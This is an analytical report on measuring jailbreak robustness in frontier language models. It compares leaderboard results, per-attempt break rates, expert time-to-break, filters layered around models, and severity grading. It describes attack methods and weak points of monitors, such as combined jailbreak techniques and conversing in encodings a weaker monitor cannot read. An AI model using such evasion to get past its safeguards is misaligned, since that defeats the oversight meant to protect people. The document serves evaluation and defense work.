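Researchers also disagree about whether developers will fix irregular behavior or whether it is a lasting property of trained models. FAR.AI is hopeful about security, writing in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." Davies (2025), who attacks models for the UK's AI Security Institute, is more cautious and says in *State of Jailbreaks* that defenders are "a long way from cracking it" when attackers are determined.

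Both are talking about security, and a company can make a chatbot more secure without making its model more regular. It can train the model to treat plain and disguised requests alike, have the model reason at length before answering, or leave the model unchanged and surround it with other programs that block harmful requests and answers. Most measurements of leading models combine the effects of all three.

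### Four models under the same attacks

In the weeks of June 29 and July 13, 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on the leading models of four companies, using the method described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker put together another 500 by hand. They tried these on harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 percent of the 72 requests in one area. The table shows how many of the attacks were universal jailbreaks and what it would cost to find one by random search.

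| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 handmade attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The differences between companies were much larger than those between successive models from one company. Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had also resisted every attack. Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.3 in biology, where the number of universal jailbreaks among the handmade attacks fell from ten to zero. In each of the other four areas, it had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

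The zeros in the table don't rule out universal jailbreaks. By the rule of three, no successes in 1,000 random attacks means that probably less than 0.3 percent of all the combinations are universal jailbreaks, but 0.3 percent of 100 million is still 300,000. The table also leaves out attacks that work on only half of the requests in an area. The automated judge missed 23.6 percent of the real successes in a sample that people had labeled. If it missed that share everywhere, an attack that worked on 90 percent of requests would score about 69 percent and stay out of the table.

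Finding a universal jailbreak costs more than 240 times as much for the two models that resisted as for Grok 4.5. But a random search finds one about once in 16 attacks for Grok and at most about once in 330 for the other two, which is a factor of 21. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the price of running each attack. A model can therefore look more secure when security is measured in dollars partly because its developer charges more for using it.

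Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks, which don't change in response to the target's answers. They note that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, but they left these for later because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. Both models that withstood FAR.AI's test have reportedly failed elsewhere. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks. It also reports that, days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the US government shut down access to it because of an alleged jailbreak limited to cybersecurity. Anthropic has since restored access.

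### Break rates in late 2026

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public competitions to attack them, has more recent figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. As of early December 2026, the tracker listed 54 models and the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets each one to help with chemical or biological weapons. These are the rates for three models in reports from mid-November.

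| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would need about 50 attempts for an even chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra, and about 12 against Gemini 4 Neon. The success rates behind these estimates can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts to show a trend from July to November, because the rates are for single attempts, while FAR.AI counted attacks that work on most requests in an area.

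Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them directly. But it collects attacks through its competitions, and a new model may resist an attack because its developer has already seen similar ones. Participants in the competitions can also adapt their attacks. Across the 24 models in the competition that ran from November 16 to 27, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

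An average success rate over all attempts hides large differences in skill between attackers. Gray Swan counts 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 competitors, and 2.8 percent of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 of the competitors ever broke a model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. A model could become much safer against the other three quarters of competitors without becoming any harder to break for those who already succeed.

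### Hours of expert work

The UK's AI Security Institute instead measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two leading systems released six months apart, and this comparison is the source of the 40-fold increase that the UK government reported. The experts broke the older system in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The newer one took them more than seven hours, and they had to invent an attack. The two attacks worked about equally well.

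This is a real improvement, but it is a single comparison, and it concerns biological misuse, which companies guard against especially heavily. Davies gives an example in which getting help with biological misuse from one model took about five hours, while getting other kinds of harmful content from it took about 10 minutes. If the model had learned in general to treat disguised and plain requests alike, it should have resisted on other topics too. The 30-fold difference suggests that the developer had added protection for biological misuse specifically, either through training or through a separate filter.

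Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough" measure. It depends on who attacks and whether they already know a trick that works, as they did for the older system. It also reflects changes in attackers as well as in models. In Davies's experience, attackers have found more sophisticated methods every time defenders have made progress. The newer system took experts seven hours to break, 42 times as long as the older one. If those same experts could by then have broken the older system in five minutes, the newer one was 84 times as hard to break.

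### Size, training and sensitivity to wording

Models' capability was only weakly related to how well they resisted attacks in a competition that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Gray Swan. Some researchers had once expected jailbreaks to become rare as models became more capable, because a model that understood a situation better would be harder to trick. The institute measured capability by scores on GPQA, the test of graduate-level science questions, and found an R² of 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the differences in robustness. Davies describes the trend as positive but far too small to explain a 40-fold change, and attributes most of the progress to companies' investment in defenses.

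A comparison across companies can't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in how much safety work their developers did. Comparing models from the same family is better, though there is little evidence of this kind. Ehghaghi and colleagues found the larger of two Qwen2.5 models harder to break, but how much harder depended on the attack.

Larger models are not consistently less sensitive to wording than smaller ones. In the rewording study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o's rate of harmful help varied by 2.7 percentage points across the five versions of the requests, while the smaller GPT-4o mini's varied by 6.2 points. Google's models showed the reverse, with 8.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.3 points for the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of these differences may be due to chance.

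Robustness to attack and consistency under rewording don't reliably improve together. In one pair of models that Ehghaghi and colleagues compared, extra safety training made a prompt-rewriting attack less successful and a gradient attack more successful. In tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5 resisted requests written in cipher far better than requests put in a different tense. A developer who tests only one kind of change could see steady progress while another kind still gets past the model.

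The best evidence that training can make a model itself behave more regularly still comes from image classifiers. Adversarial training has made them much more resistant to attack without any filter, so the whole improvement is in the model. But the improvement applies to one precisely defined kind of small change to an image, and text has no good equivalent.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which could make their behavior more regular. Suppose a model restates each request in plain words before deciding whether to help. If it restates a request the same way whether the request is phrased as a historical question, a scene in a play or a blunt command, it should also make the same decision each time. The model would still fail on any disguised request that it restated wrongly.

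Developers can also train for this directly. Timm and colleagues recommend deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason explicitly about conflicting instructions before it acts. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave, describes him as having been pessimistic about defenses against misuse until recently, and points to the rise of reasoning as one thing that has changed.

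Timm and colleagues say that higher reasoning levels generally make models harder to jailbreak, because the model has more room to recognize a trick and a separate monitor has more text in which to spot one. Only better recognition by the model would change its own behavior. With a monitor, the model might produce harmful answers just as often as before, but the company would block them before they reached the user.

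FAR.AI's results suggest that reasoning alone does not prevent universal jailbreaks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still had many at their highest available reasoning levels. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium level in the first round, and no attack on them did well enough to reach the later rounds as a universal jailbreak. More reasoning therefore can't explain why these two did better. To measure the effect of reasoning, a tester would have to attack one model at several reasoning levels with all monitors switched off.

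### Filters around the model

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) separates safeguards in the model from safeguards in its deployment. Developers can change the model by removing dangerous material from its training data or training it to refuse. In deployment, they can monitor conversations and control who gets access. Leading companies combine these. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists model alignment alongside sandboxing (confining the model to an isolated environment), safeguards that block content, and monitoring. Anthropic describes the classifiers around Claude Fable 5 as separate AI systems that block dangerous uses in cybersecurity.

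Timm and colleagues attribute the best safeguards they tested to more than a year of work on such layers. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered defenses with ChatGPT Agent that July. FAR.AI attacked the models through their developers' own services, so its zeros are results for the models and their safeguards together.

A filter can make a system safer and less regular at the same time. Let *p*(*x*) be the chance that the model writes a harmful answer to prompt *x*, and *q*(*x*) the chance that the filter lets such an answer through. The chance that the user receives it is

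*s*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) · *q*(*x*)

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 90 percent of the time to each of 100 wordings of a request. Its behavior is bad, but perfectly regular across these wordings. The developer then adds a filter that always catches 98 of the wordings and always misses the other two. The average rate of harmful answers falls from 90 to 1.8 percent, but the filtered system is less regular than the model alone, because the rate is now zero for the wordings the filter catches and still 90 percent for the two it misses. A tester who tried ten of the wordings at random would have about an 81 percent chance of picking only wordings the filter catches, and so seeing no harmful answers.

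A filter can also protect nearby inputs by widening its margin, even if it is as steep as before. Doubling the margin doubles the distance within which the filter's decision is sure to stay the same. But a wider margin makes the model less useful. SecurityBrief UK reports that Claude Fable 5 has a wider "safety margin" than earlier models, so its classifiers may block harmless prompts that they can't clearly determine are safe.

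Several layers of defense add less protection when they fail on the same prompts. If 5 percent of attacks get past the model's own refusals and 5 percent get past the filter, 0.25 percent get past both when the failures are independent, but 5 percent do when the same disguises fool both. More capable models can also create new gaps. The UK AI Security Institute points out that an attacker may be able to converse with a strong model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitor doesn't understand. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring a model's reasoning and internal activity as well as its text, since a disguise in the text may not hide what the model is computing.

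Testing the whole system is the right approach for a company that wants to know what its customers can extract, but the result applies only while the same layers of protection are in place. Some customers use interfaces that lack certain safeguards, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its filters. The model alone can be easy to attack. Struppek and colleagues found that simple attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always succeeded.

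Rankings that mix the two kinds of model need careful reading for the same reason. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on December 1 that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusals. It tests proprietary models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This imitates what a motivated attacker would face. But a proprietary model could score higher than an open one because of its filters, so the index would not show which model behaves more regularly.

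### How serious a break is

In a count of jailbreaks, a trick that produces one minor fact weighs the same as one that gives access to a whole area of dangerous knowledge. In 2026, Anthropic proposed a draft scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. SecurityBrief UK reports that the scale uses four measures, including how much capability the attacker gains and how broad the gain is.

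In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, proposed a more general rating system, which grades a jailbreak by the capability gained, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the system to CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws.

Scope matters most for judging regularity because it separates an isolated failure from one that covers many requests. Neither scale measures how similar a failing prompt is to the prompts a model passed in testing, so a severe jailbreak could be a tiny change to one of those prompts or a completely new kind of input.

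Grading severity also helps avoid mistaking a fall in the number of breaks for a fall in harm. Suppose a new model breaks half as often as the old one, but each break gives the attacker three times as much useful help. The expected harm per attempt has then risen by half. This could happen as models become more capable. Timm and colleagues cite research which found that weaker models lost much of their ability when jailbroken, but more capable models do not.

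### Data that would separate the explanations

Trends across models are hard to measure because attackers learn. Developers have had time to prepare for an old set of attacks, so testing with it makes new models look better than they are, but switching to a new set makes comparisons with earlier results unreliable. MLCommons (2026), an engineering consortium that builds benchmarks, faces this problem with its jailbreak test. It plans to revise its list of attack types as new ones appear while keeping the list's structure stable.

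One solution is to run both the old and the new attacks on some of the same models, much as statisticians link price indexes when the basket of goods changes. If the new attacks succeed twice as often as the old ones on an unchanged model, the difference comes from the attacks. For human attackers, testers could give new teams equal time on old and new models. The teams would have to work without the published jailbreaks for the old models, or those models would look weaker than they were when they came out.

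The measure should also separate a model's irregularity from its general willingness to help with harmful requests. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes the Resilience Gap, the difference between a system's safety under ordinary conditions and its safety under attack, as rated by the same judge. The first release covered 39 text models. A model that gives unsafe answers to 40 percent of plain requests and 45 percent of disguised ones has a gap of 5 points. A model that goes from 1 to 11 percent is much safer, but its gap is 10 points because its behavior changes more under attack.

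To find the cause of an improvement, a tester would need each generation of a model in three forms: without filters and with little reasoning, without filters and with more reasoning, and with all its filters. The tester would try the old attacks on each form, have new teams attack it, and give it a fixed set of reworded requests. Some of these requests would be harmless, so that a model couldn't appear consistent just by refusing everything.

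If irregular behavior is a temporary defect, each new generation of models, tested without filters, should respond more consistently to reworded requests and take new attackers longer to break. If it is lasting, the filtered systems may keep improving while the models inside them fail about as quickly as before. Progress could also be limited to the topics developers focus on, such as biological misuse. Independent testers can already run most of these tests on open-weight models, but for the leading proprietary models they would need the developers to switch the filters off.
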